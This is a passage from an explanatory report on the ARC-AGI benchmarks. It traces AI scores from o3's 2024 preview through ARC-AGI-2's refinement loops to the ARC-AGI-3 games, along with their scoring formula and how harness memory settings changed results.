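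Their criticism of the benchmark is more convincing, since it holds regardless of how o3 worked. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, also finds that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning and are vulnerable to brute-force search. Interconnects notes that Chollet reported in December 2024 that a large ensemble of the low-compute contest programs could score 81% on the private tasks, though no single entry had passed 60%.

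Mitchell first called the method brute force too, then withdrew the term in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. She now preferred "heuristic search", meaning a search guided by imperfect but informed guesses, because a trained network was generating the attempts intelligently. Her remaining objection was about the purpose of ARC. She had valued it because a solver was supposed to need little or no practice on the domain, only a few examples per task, and modest computing power. The 2024 contest winners had violated all three assumptions, and o3 had clearly violated the one about computing power. She called the contest results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay arguing that general methods with huge amounts of data and computation beat built-in knowledge.

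Mitchell also asked whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles or had found a narrower pattern that happened to give the right grid. The December scores were not enough to tell which, and she proposed testing models on variations of each task and on the same ideas outside ARC.

### ARC-AGI-1 after o3

In mid-2025 ARC Prize compared reasoning systems from all the major laboratories and still recommended o3 for the highest accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. A year later, models had nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's results page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% in June 2026, and the leading models still shared that score in November. On 100 tasks, 98.5% means missing one and a half, so the models may all be failing the same one or two. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues, which suggests that little room for improvement is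 left.

The preview's 87.5% soon became a common score. In August 2026, ARC Prize lists the same result for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for Willison to run on a laptop. These later scores add less to the argument than their size suggests, because ARC Prize believes newer models have trained on enormous numbers of ARC-like puzzles. The results from 2024 and early 2025 are more informative because those models had less known training on such puzzles.

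The o3 preview weakened the hybrid claim more than any of the skeptics' other claims. It wrote its grids directly, without running a program or using a hand-made library of operations, and scored far higher than any earlier system that had used them. There is good evidence for only one added mechanism, a vote among answers. Marcus and Chollet had asked for more than a system that reasons in words, though someone can still argue that words are symbols.

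o3's results weakened the memorization claim but did not refute it. The model solved hidden tasks whose rules it had to work out from a few examples, and the released version solved about half of them without direct training on ARC. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim, that networks can solve only close copies of what they have seen. A milder version is still defensible because the hidden tasks shared their format and many of their elements with public ones.

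The scaling claim held up better. Years of larger models had raised the score by a few points, and then a new kind of training, combined with more computing per question, raised it by 70. Supporters of scale could answer that OpenAI got from o1 to o3 by scaling up reinforcement learning, and Lambert suspected that the underlying network had also grown. But reinforcement learning on long reasoning changed the method as well as the scale.

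The o3 results strengthened the efficiency claim. The model wrote about 57 million tokens for each small puzzle at 1,024 attempts, and more than 300,000 even at six attempts.

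## ARC-AGI-2 and repeated revision of answers, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025, three months after the o3 preview passed 85% on the first version. The new puzzles kept the old format and scoring, but the best models solved only about 3% of them. By November 2026 the top score was 95.8%. Much of the early progress came from software that made a model test its answer, look at the errors and try again.

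### What changed in the puzzles

The foundation removed the kinds of task that brute-force search could solve, which had made up about half of the hidden tasks in the 2020 contest. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* describes the difficulties that the designers wanted in their place. Variations on the worked puzzle from the first section, in which the larger shape takes the color of the smaller one, can illustrate two of them:

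- Several rules interact. Suppose the surviving shape also slides toward the place where the other shape was, and leaves a trail in its new color. The output shows only the combined effect, so a solver can't confirm one rule until it has worked out the others.
- A rule depends on context. Suppose the larger shape survives on a background of 0s and the smaller one survives on a background of 7s. A solver that finds either half of the rule will fit some examples and fail the rest.

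The third difficulty is symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. A grid might contain several large gray shapes, each with one, two or three holes. A strip in one corner shows a small figure with one hole next to a red cell, one with two holes next to a blue cell, and one with three holes next to a green cell. The solver has to realize that the strip is a key and paint each gray shape according to its number of holes. Nothing labels the strip as a key, and its colors can change from one grid to the next, so memorizing "one hole means red" would fail on the test input.

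Chollet and colleagues report that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. The best early score for a model was 3.0%, or about four of the 120 semi-private tasks.

### A refinement loop, step by step

A refinement loop is a cycle in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. Here is how a loop might handle the variation in which the background decides which shape survives:

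1. The language model reads the examples and writes a program that keeps the larger shape.
2. Ordinary software runs the program on every example input.
3. The software compares the results with the correct outputs. Suppose the first and third examples match, but in the second the program kept the wrong shape. The software sends the model its program along with this error.
4. The model notices that only the second example has a background of 7s, and adds a condition to the program. The software runs the new version, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until every example matches or the budget runs out.
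5. Several independent runs go through the same process. The system counts their answers to the test input and submits the two most common.

The finished program might be:

```
def transform(grid):
    drop, keep = sorted(find_shapes(grid), key=cell_count)
    if background(grid) == 7:
        drop, keep = keep, drop
    return draw(keep, color=drop.color, on=blank(grid))
```

Greenblatt's 2024 system also revised its programs, but it wrote thousands of them and did only one round of revision. The 2025 systems used stronger models and could do many rounds.

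A loop that checks each program against the examples has an advantage over a simple vote. If a model has a 10% chance of writing the right program on each try, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If only one of the ten programs is right, a vote would probably miss it, but the check can identify it as long as no wrong program also fits the examples. Feedback should also make later tries better than the first.

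### Poetiq's loop and Berman's instructions in English

The startup Poetiq built the best-known system for repeatedly revising answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes how the system directs an existing model to write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, fixes the errors, and combines several independent runs. Poetiq did not train the underlying models.

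This makes it possible to compare the same model with and without the loop. ARC Prize (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, at $0.81 per task, and 54% with Poetiq's loop, at about $31 per task. The loop added 23 percentage points at 38 times the cost, or between four and five points for each doubling of cost. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from the extra computation, because nobody tested Gemini 3 Pro at $31 per task without the loop.

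A better model can also make the loop cheaper. In December 2025, Poetiq reported a score of 75% on the public tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, for less than $8 per task. Poetiq suggested that this setting cost less than the one below it because the model reached correct answers sooner.

Jeremy Berman had evolved Python programs for ARC-AGI-1, but for ARC-AGI-2 he evolved instructions in plain English. He explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the new puzzles' rules were often too complicated to express neatly in Python. One model writes the instructions and a second model applies them to the examples. The system ranks the instructions by their results and develops new ones from the best. With xAI's Grok 4, it scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*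 (2026). The same source lists 26.0% for a similar system by Eric Pang, which wrote Python and built up a library of reusable pieces.

English can express a rule such as "paint each shape the way the key shows" in a few words, but checking it is less reliable than checking a Python program. The program gives the same result every time, whereas the second model may misread a good English instruction or get the right answer from a bad one. Poetiq's later scores suggest that Python was not the obstacle Berman thought it was, at least for stronger models.

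Repeated revision can't help a model that never gets close to the rule. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes three months of work on ARC-AGI-2 that extended SOAR, a system that trains a language model on its own attempts at writing and revising programs. SOAR had solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but the extended version scored 1.67% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

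Chollet and colleagues called the refinement loop the defining theme of 2025, but they used the term broadly. It covered both test-time training, in which the system revises a network's weights, and the long reasoning that a model writes before answering. Nearly every successful ARC system since 2023 has a refinement loop in that sense. A narrower definition, which requires a separate check on each proposed rule, is more useful for judging the hybrid claim.

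### From 3% to 95.8%

The table shows the main scores of commercial models, with and without added loops. All are semi-private results that ARC Prize published, except Poetiq's own figure for the public tasks.

| Date of report | System | Set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 and o3-mini | Semi-private | 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
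| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Semi-private | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's loop | Public | 75% | under $8 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Modality-driven search | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Semi-private | 89.2% | |
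| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Semi-private | 92.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | Semi-private | 95.0% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | |

The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) set the February record of 72.9%. It generates candidate answers in several ways, including by writing code, and judges the reasoning behind them. It scored 76.1% on the public tasks. The small gap suggests that public scores on ARC-AGI-2 are only slightly inflated, unlike many on ARC-AGI-1. Poetiq's results also suggest this. Its system scored above 60% on the public tasks in November 2025, and the Gemini version that ARC Prize tested soon afterward scored 54% on the semi-private ones.

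Systems with added revision loops led only briefly. GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's Gemini result without an added loop, at about half the cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored between 69% and 75%, according to IntuitionLabs, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of the February record. The foundation's default conditions for the grid puzzles don't allow a model to run code, so the later models reached these scores without the exact checking that Poetiq's software provided.

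ARC Prize had predicted in December 2025 that such loops would move "behind the API", meaning inside the companies' own systems. This probably happened in part, since reasoning models already test and correct their ideas in words. Gemini 3 Pro solved one easy ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's version for longer reasoning, wrote 138,000 tokens on the same task. ARC Prize also quoted a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 found that its solution broke one of the puzzle's constraints and looked for another solution. But the companies publish too little to show how much of the later improvement came from each of longer reasoning, larger networks and practice on similar puzzles.

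### The offline contests of 2025 and 2026

Contest entries improved even faster than commercial models, though they started later. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.03% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task. NVIDIA reported that Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget built the system around a language model with four billion weights. It extended the ARChitects' 2024 method, training on large numbers of artificial puzzles and then, at test time, on each new one. According to ARC Prize, the entry also included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its own answer.

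NVIDIA said the small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. It did outperform o3, but Claude Opus 4.5 soon scored 37.6% at eleven times the small model's cost.

The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a masked-diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a grid and can therefore use the cells on every side. Their 2024 system wrote each grid one cell after another, so an early mistake could spoil everything that followed. The new model also fed its answer back into itself for further correction. This too is a refinement loop in the broad sense, although it involves no program or written rule.

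The 2026 contest kept the target of 85% on the private tasks and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, required prizewinners to publish their code. Faisal reports that the foundation released the results on December 4 and that four teams had passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, nearly four times NVARC's score a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

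Neither news report explains how Chen's system works. Another highly ranked entry, by Frieder, used a refinement loop. Several copies of an open model wrote and tested programs separately, then a further step inspected and revised their answers. That entry passed 85% on the live ranking, so a loop of this kind could reach the target without a commercial model, though Chen may not have used one.

Symbolic search also improved. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built AlexNot, a program with no neural network, which evolves candidate programs and favors those that describe the examples most compactly. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%), taking about 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that a combination of AlexNot and NVARC's 2025 system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.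 That is higher than NVARC's 24.03%, though the two figures come from different sets of hidden tasks. Search evidently worked better on the puzzles than their designers had hoped, but on its own it remained far behind the best networks.

### Was the first success shallow?

The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Accounts of ARC-AGI-2 often say that o3 fell from nearly 90% to 3%, but the higher score came from the preview version on ARC-AGI-1.

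The fall was still very large, which may mean that the first success was shallow. The preview may have learned from the public tasks the kinds of rules that ARC's designers favored, without acquiring much ability to work out others. The Decoder explains the recovery in a similar way, saying that companies tuned their systems to a visible target until they hit it, and that this produced "specialized reasoning machines" instead of general intelligence.

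The other reading is that ARC-AGI-2 was harder in degree. If a puzzle requires several steps and any mistake gives a score of zero, a modest error rate at each step becomes a very high failure rate overall. Suppose, as a rough model, that an ARC-AGI-1 task is one step and an ARC-AGI-2 task is five steps of the same difficulty. A system that gets 53% on the first version would get 0.53<sup>5</sup>, or about 4%, on the second, which is close to the released o3's score of 3%.

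The same calculation fits many of the models on the 2026 results page of ARC Prize:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Five-step prediction | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 4% | 10.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 22% | 23.5% |
| Inkling Small | 84.0% | 42% | 40.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 56% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 75% | 72.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 93% | 95.8% |

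Five is just the whole number that fits well, and real tasks don't divide so neatly. Some models also scored far from the prediction. Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.6 both scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a prediction of 51% on ARC-AGI-2, but they scored 42.4% and 67.1%. Even so, the pattern shows that scores can fall from 53% to 3% without a missing ability. It also helps explain why they recovered so quickly, because raising accuracy on each step from 53% to 90% would raise the score on five steps from 4% to 59%.

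The o3 preview fits this model badly. Even its lower ARC-AGI-1 score of 75.7% implies about 25% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the foundation's estimate of 4%. The foundation based that estimate on partial results, but a gap this large suggests that some of the preview's skill was specific to the first set of puzzles. This partly supports the shallow reading for the preview, but the difference in degree is enough to explain the released o3's results.

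The recovery doesn't show whether later models reason better in general. ARC Prize saw signs that they had trained on ARC data, and practice on enough similar puzzles could raise scores on both versions, just as a general improvement in reasoning would. Chen's program could not have looked up the answers, because the private tasks had never gone to any company and the program ran offline, but it may have learned from very similar puzzles.

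### The skeptics' claims after ARC-AGI-2

The launch of ARC-AGI-2 was a fairer test of the memorization claim than the later rise in scores, because the puzzles were new and the first models tested had little or no chance to train on them. The models failed, as the claim predicts. But models that could handle new rules and made too many mistakes on long ones would also have failed, so the result favors the skeptics only moderately. The later scores of over 90% rule out a fixed limit on what networks can do with puzzles of this type, but are weaker evidence of how networks handle an unfamiliar type.

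High scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not depend on explicit programs, though for about half a year the evidence for the hybrid claim looked strong. A model with a program-checking loop scored 23 points more than the same model without one, much as Chollet's 2017 proposal would suggest. Then models that returned grids without running code overtook every system with an added loop on the foundation's list. Explicit programs helped the models of 2025 and still helped offline entrants in 2026.

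The scaling claim is harder to assess than it was for GPT-4o or o3, since companies changed their models' size, training and use of computation together. NVARC's win is evidence for the skeptics' view, because its network with four billion weights scored eight times as high as o3, and the gain came from well-chosen practice and training on each puzzle.

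## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not show how models would handle a kind of problem they had not practiced. On March 25, 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that players start without being told the rules, controls or goal. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes.

### Why the foundation left grid puzzles

Chollet and colleagues called the games the first major change of format since 2019. The foundation made the change partly because it suspected that companies had trained their models on the grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which color, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC uses for those numbers.

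The other reason was that a grid puzzle leaves out much of what people do in an unfamiliar situation. It supplies all the evidence at the start, and the goal is clearly to produce the missing grid, so the solver never has to decide what to try next or what would count as success.

The designers also tried to make practice less useful. The hidden games mostly work differently from the public ones. To check that the games were varied, the foundation looked for pairs that a single program could solve in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. A company could still generate thousands of similar games to train on, and the foundation acknowledges that risk.

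### What the player sees and does

On each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, sometimes preceded by a short animation. Nothing moves until the player acts. ARC Prize lists the possible actions in its documentation:

- four keys that usually work as up, down, left and right
- a fifth key whose effect varies, such as rotating or picking up an object
- a click on any cell
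- undo and reset

Each game shows the player which actions are available but not what they do. If clicking is allowed, the player can click any of 4,096 cells, with no hint about which ones respond.

For commercial models, the launch prompt began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It also included instructions for submitting an action and an explanation that the model would receive its whole reply back on the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. Only actions that affect the game count toward the score, so reasoning between turns does not lower it.

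The game ls20 is a typical example. The player moves a block around a map while carrying a symbol, or "key", that has to match the exit. A bar shows how many steps remain, and the level restarts when they run out. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how the 2025 preview version developed:

- Level 1: The key has the wrong shape. The player has to find an object on the map that changes it, then go to the exit.
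- Level 2: The map also has energy pellets, which refill the supply of steps.
- Level 3: The key's color has to match as well as its shape.
- Later levels: The game keeps adding complications. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, notes that the key's rotation must match too, and that the player has to check whether each stop on a route leaves enough steps for the next.
- Level 8: The player can see only part of the map.

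The released version has seven levels. As in the other games, the first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned.

### The four abilities

The foundation designed the games to test four abilities, which ls20 can illustrate:

- **Exploration** means gathering information by acting. The player presses keys and touches objects to see what changes.
- **Modeling** means turning those observations into rules that predict what will happen. For instance, touching a certain object always changes the key's shape.
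- **Goal-setting** means working out what to aim for. Nothing labels the exit, so the player has to guess that the key should match the symbol there.
- **Planning and execution** means finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and correcting it when something goes wrong. In ls20, the route has to include the right changes to the key and end at the exit before the steps run out.

The grid puzzles mainly tested modeling. In the games, a weakness in any of the four can prevent a player from finishing a level.

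### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an AI system takes on each level with a human baseline. About ten members of the public tried each game once, without having seen it before. The foundation sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle counts when the number of people is even.

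The technical report gives these formulas:

```
level score:  S = min(1.15, h / a)²

game score:   E = min( sum of w over completed levels / sum of w over all levels,
                       sum of w × S over all levels   / sum of w over all levels )

total score:  T = average of E over all games
```

Here *h* is the baseline number of actions, *a* is the number the system took, and *w* is the level's number, so level 7 counts seven times as much as level 1. S is zero for an unfinished level. The first part of the game formula prevents very fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished levels.

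Suppose a system plays a game with seven levels. It matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the third, and never finishes the fourth.

| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 7 | 22 | | Unfinished | 0 | 0 |
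| Total | 28 | | | | 3.75 |

The score for the third level is (30/60)², or 25%, and the game score is 3.75/28, or 13.4%. Matching the baseline on level 3 would have raised the game score only to 21.4%. A system that finished every level at twice the baseline would score 25%.

The formula squares the ratio to penalize blind trial and error. Replying to critics on Hacker News, Chollet said the design also rewards progress beyond the introductory levels and follows a standard measure from robot navigation. In official runs, the foundation stops a system that has used five times the baseline on a level, because finishing the level after that would earn less than 4%. The foundation considers the lost credit negligible, but stopping also prevents the system from earning points on later levels.

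As written, the scoring formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level completed very quickly could earn 1.32. The report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* give the maximum as 1.15. The discrepancy did not affect the comparison at launch, when models rarely finished a level.

### The 2025 preview

The foundation tried out the format in July and August 2025 with six games, three public and three private. It ran a 30-day contest and tested eight entries on the private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results, including these four:

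| Entry | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Neural network that predicts which actions will change the picture | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states, plus a small neural network | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited states | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |

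StochasticGoose, built by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, won without a language model. In one public game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which objects responded. The last entry in the table was Rudakov and colleagues' program, which involved no training. It recorded every state it reached and every action it tried, then headed for the nearest untried action. In ls20 it struggled from level 3 on because there were too many states to explore.

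The language model entry completed fewer levels but scored higher than two of the search programs because it used far fewer actions. It still explored poorly. Rudakov and colleagues found that, with 4,000 actions per game, a program choosing actions at random completed six private levels, one more than the language model entry.

The foundation concluded that some preview games were too easy to beat by random search. For the full version, it aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries, though introductory levels could be easier. For example, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20.

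### The launch scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, all four leading commercial models scored below 1%, but sources disagree about which scored highest and by how much. The table compares The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a copy of the early leaderboard on Elektrine, and the foundation's revised technical report.

| Model | The Decoder | Early leaderboard | Revised report |
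|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.2% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.2% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.3% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.10% |

The best figure to use is 0.50%, because it comes from the report that sets out the current scoring rules, which later scores also follow. The launch announcement's 0.26% matches GPT-5.4's score under the original rules, which used a different baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change of baseline to April 14.

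The new rules can't explain every difference in the scores. GPT-5.4's score fell, even though the rules made the baseline easier to match and raised the limit on each level, neither of which could lower a score. The foundation may have run the models again or altered some of the hidden games, since it altered 15 public games on the same day.

A score of 0.50% means very little progress. If every hidden game had seven levels, a model could get that score by finishing the first level of about eight of the 55 games at the baseline pace and no other levels.

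The foundation's slogan, "Humans score 100%", is misleading beside these figures. It means that at least two people finished each game, not that the average person scored 100%. Only six of 13 testers finished ls20. *momom2's Shortform* estimates from the report's graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%, and objects that squaring the ratio makes weak results look even weaker. Both criticisms are reasonable, but correcting for them would still leave a very large gap. Even without the squaring, a model that finished only a few first levels would score very little.

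### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. To find out why, the foundation studied 160 recorded runs on the public games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, then had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it step by step. The agents also looked for patterns across games and between the two models, and a person checked the findings.

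The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. But it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

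The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its actions testing that idea. Elsewhere the models thought they were playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, had described the same problem in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said a model would decide it was playing Pac-Man, for instance, and be unable to abandon the idea.

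In other runs, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets until the run ended. It scored 2.04% for the game. The first of the seven levels is worth at most 3.57%, so the score implies a baseline of 28 actions. Opus 4.7 was fairly close to that baseline despite its mistake, so an early win can be weak evidence of understanding.

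Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when the theory was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one but didn't commit to it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images, then kept considering whether the game was Tetris or the Tower of Hanoi.

GPT-5.5 didn't output its reasoning under the standard test conditions, so the foundation analyzed separate runs in which it prompted the model for explanations. The model may have played differently in those runs. The foundation also gave no counts for the three kinds of failure.

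### The skeptics' case in spring 2026

These results were some of the best evidence yet for the memorization claim. The format was new, most of the games had never been public, and the models failed at something ordinary people could do. The models also often mistook the games for familiar ones, as one would expect of systems that rely heavily on their training data.

Opus 4.6 had scored around 70% on ARC-AGI-2, and the leading models could already solve very hard mathematics problems. The foundation argued that reasoning models do well where they have plenty of relevant knowledge and where software can check their answers during training. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. Skeptics could fairly conclude that skill at such problems had not given the models a general ability to learn easy but unfamiliar games.

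The models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not prove that they were unable to explore or infer rules. A model also had to read a grid of 4,096 cells and keep track of many turns, and a failure at either could look like a failure to learn. *DiG-bench* (August 2026) tested this by recreating the logic of five public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% at launch, finished every level of all five, averaging 29 actions per level compared with 47 for people. The text versions left out some of the spatial reasoning, so they were probably easier, but the results show that the model could discover unstated rules by acting.

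The foundation argued that reading the grids was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a specially built harness. But that harness let the model use code to search and process its earlier observations, which could have helped it read the grids.

The scores also supported the scaling claim, since years of growth in models and training data had not produced the ability to play these games. They were weaker evidence for the efficiency claim than the metric's name suggests, because a model that never finishes a level scores zero however few actions it takes. The launch scores therefore mostly measured failure to finish levels, and they did not justify predicting that the failures would last. Around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 1.5%, and by September GPT-6 Astra scored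 close to 100% with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

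## Memory, notes and code: how ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 100%

A game of ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of moves, and a language model retains nothing between moves except the text its harness sends back. By mid-November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 97%. The models had improved, and the foundation had also begun testing them with better memory.

### What a harness keeps between moves

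Each move is a separate request to a company's computers. The harness sends the current grid with a record of what came before, and the model reasons about it and replies with an action. Companies usually hide the reasoning and show only the reply. ARC Prize has two official harnesses, which treat the hidden reasoning differently:

- The **Standard harness** gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can write notes in its visible reply, and the harness carries them forward, but it discards the hidden reasoning after each move.
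- The **Provider Adapter** uses features that the company designed for long conversations. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the company's software condenses it, a step called compaction.

By default, neither harness lets the model run code.

The game ls20, in which the player carries a key that has to match the exit, illustrates the difference. Suppose a model works out that touching a certain object changes the key's shape, and that the key needs two changes to match the exit. It plans to touch the object twice, collect an energy pellet and go to the exit. It presses "up" and leaves the note "moving toward the shape changer". On the next move, the Standard harness returns the note but not the reasoning. The model has to work out again how many changes the key needs, and it may get a different answer or leave out the pellet. A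 careful player would have written down the whole plan, but a model that always kept its reasoning during training had little reason to learn to do so.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. They investigated, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. It discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Grids made up most of that text, and a full grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see only about the last 40 grids.

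OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In one six-level game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the new settings. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with two official scores, 7.8% for the same model and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The official scores are for the semi-private games, so neither comparison is sound. The fair comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%, still nearly a tripling. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

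The foundation replied that one standard setup, without company-specific settings, kept the comparison between models fair. Chollet then ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and costs. From September, the foundation published results for both harnesses.

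### The official scores

The table shows the main scores on the semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably Provider Adapter | 97.7% |
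| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and does not name the harness, so this report infers which harness Fable 5.2 used. The page lists the adapter score for GPT-6, so it seems to show each model's best result.

According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting, so a higher setting might have raised its 30.2% score. The model completed five public games that no other model had beaten.

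When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison in the site's own coverage, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, an increase that better memory in the harness can't explain.

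The foundation also ran Astra at several reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before each move. ARC Prize gives these scores:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A model that keeps its earlier conclusions needs much less reasoning on each move than one that has to work out the game again every time. That would explain why the setting made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter.

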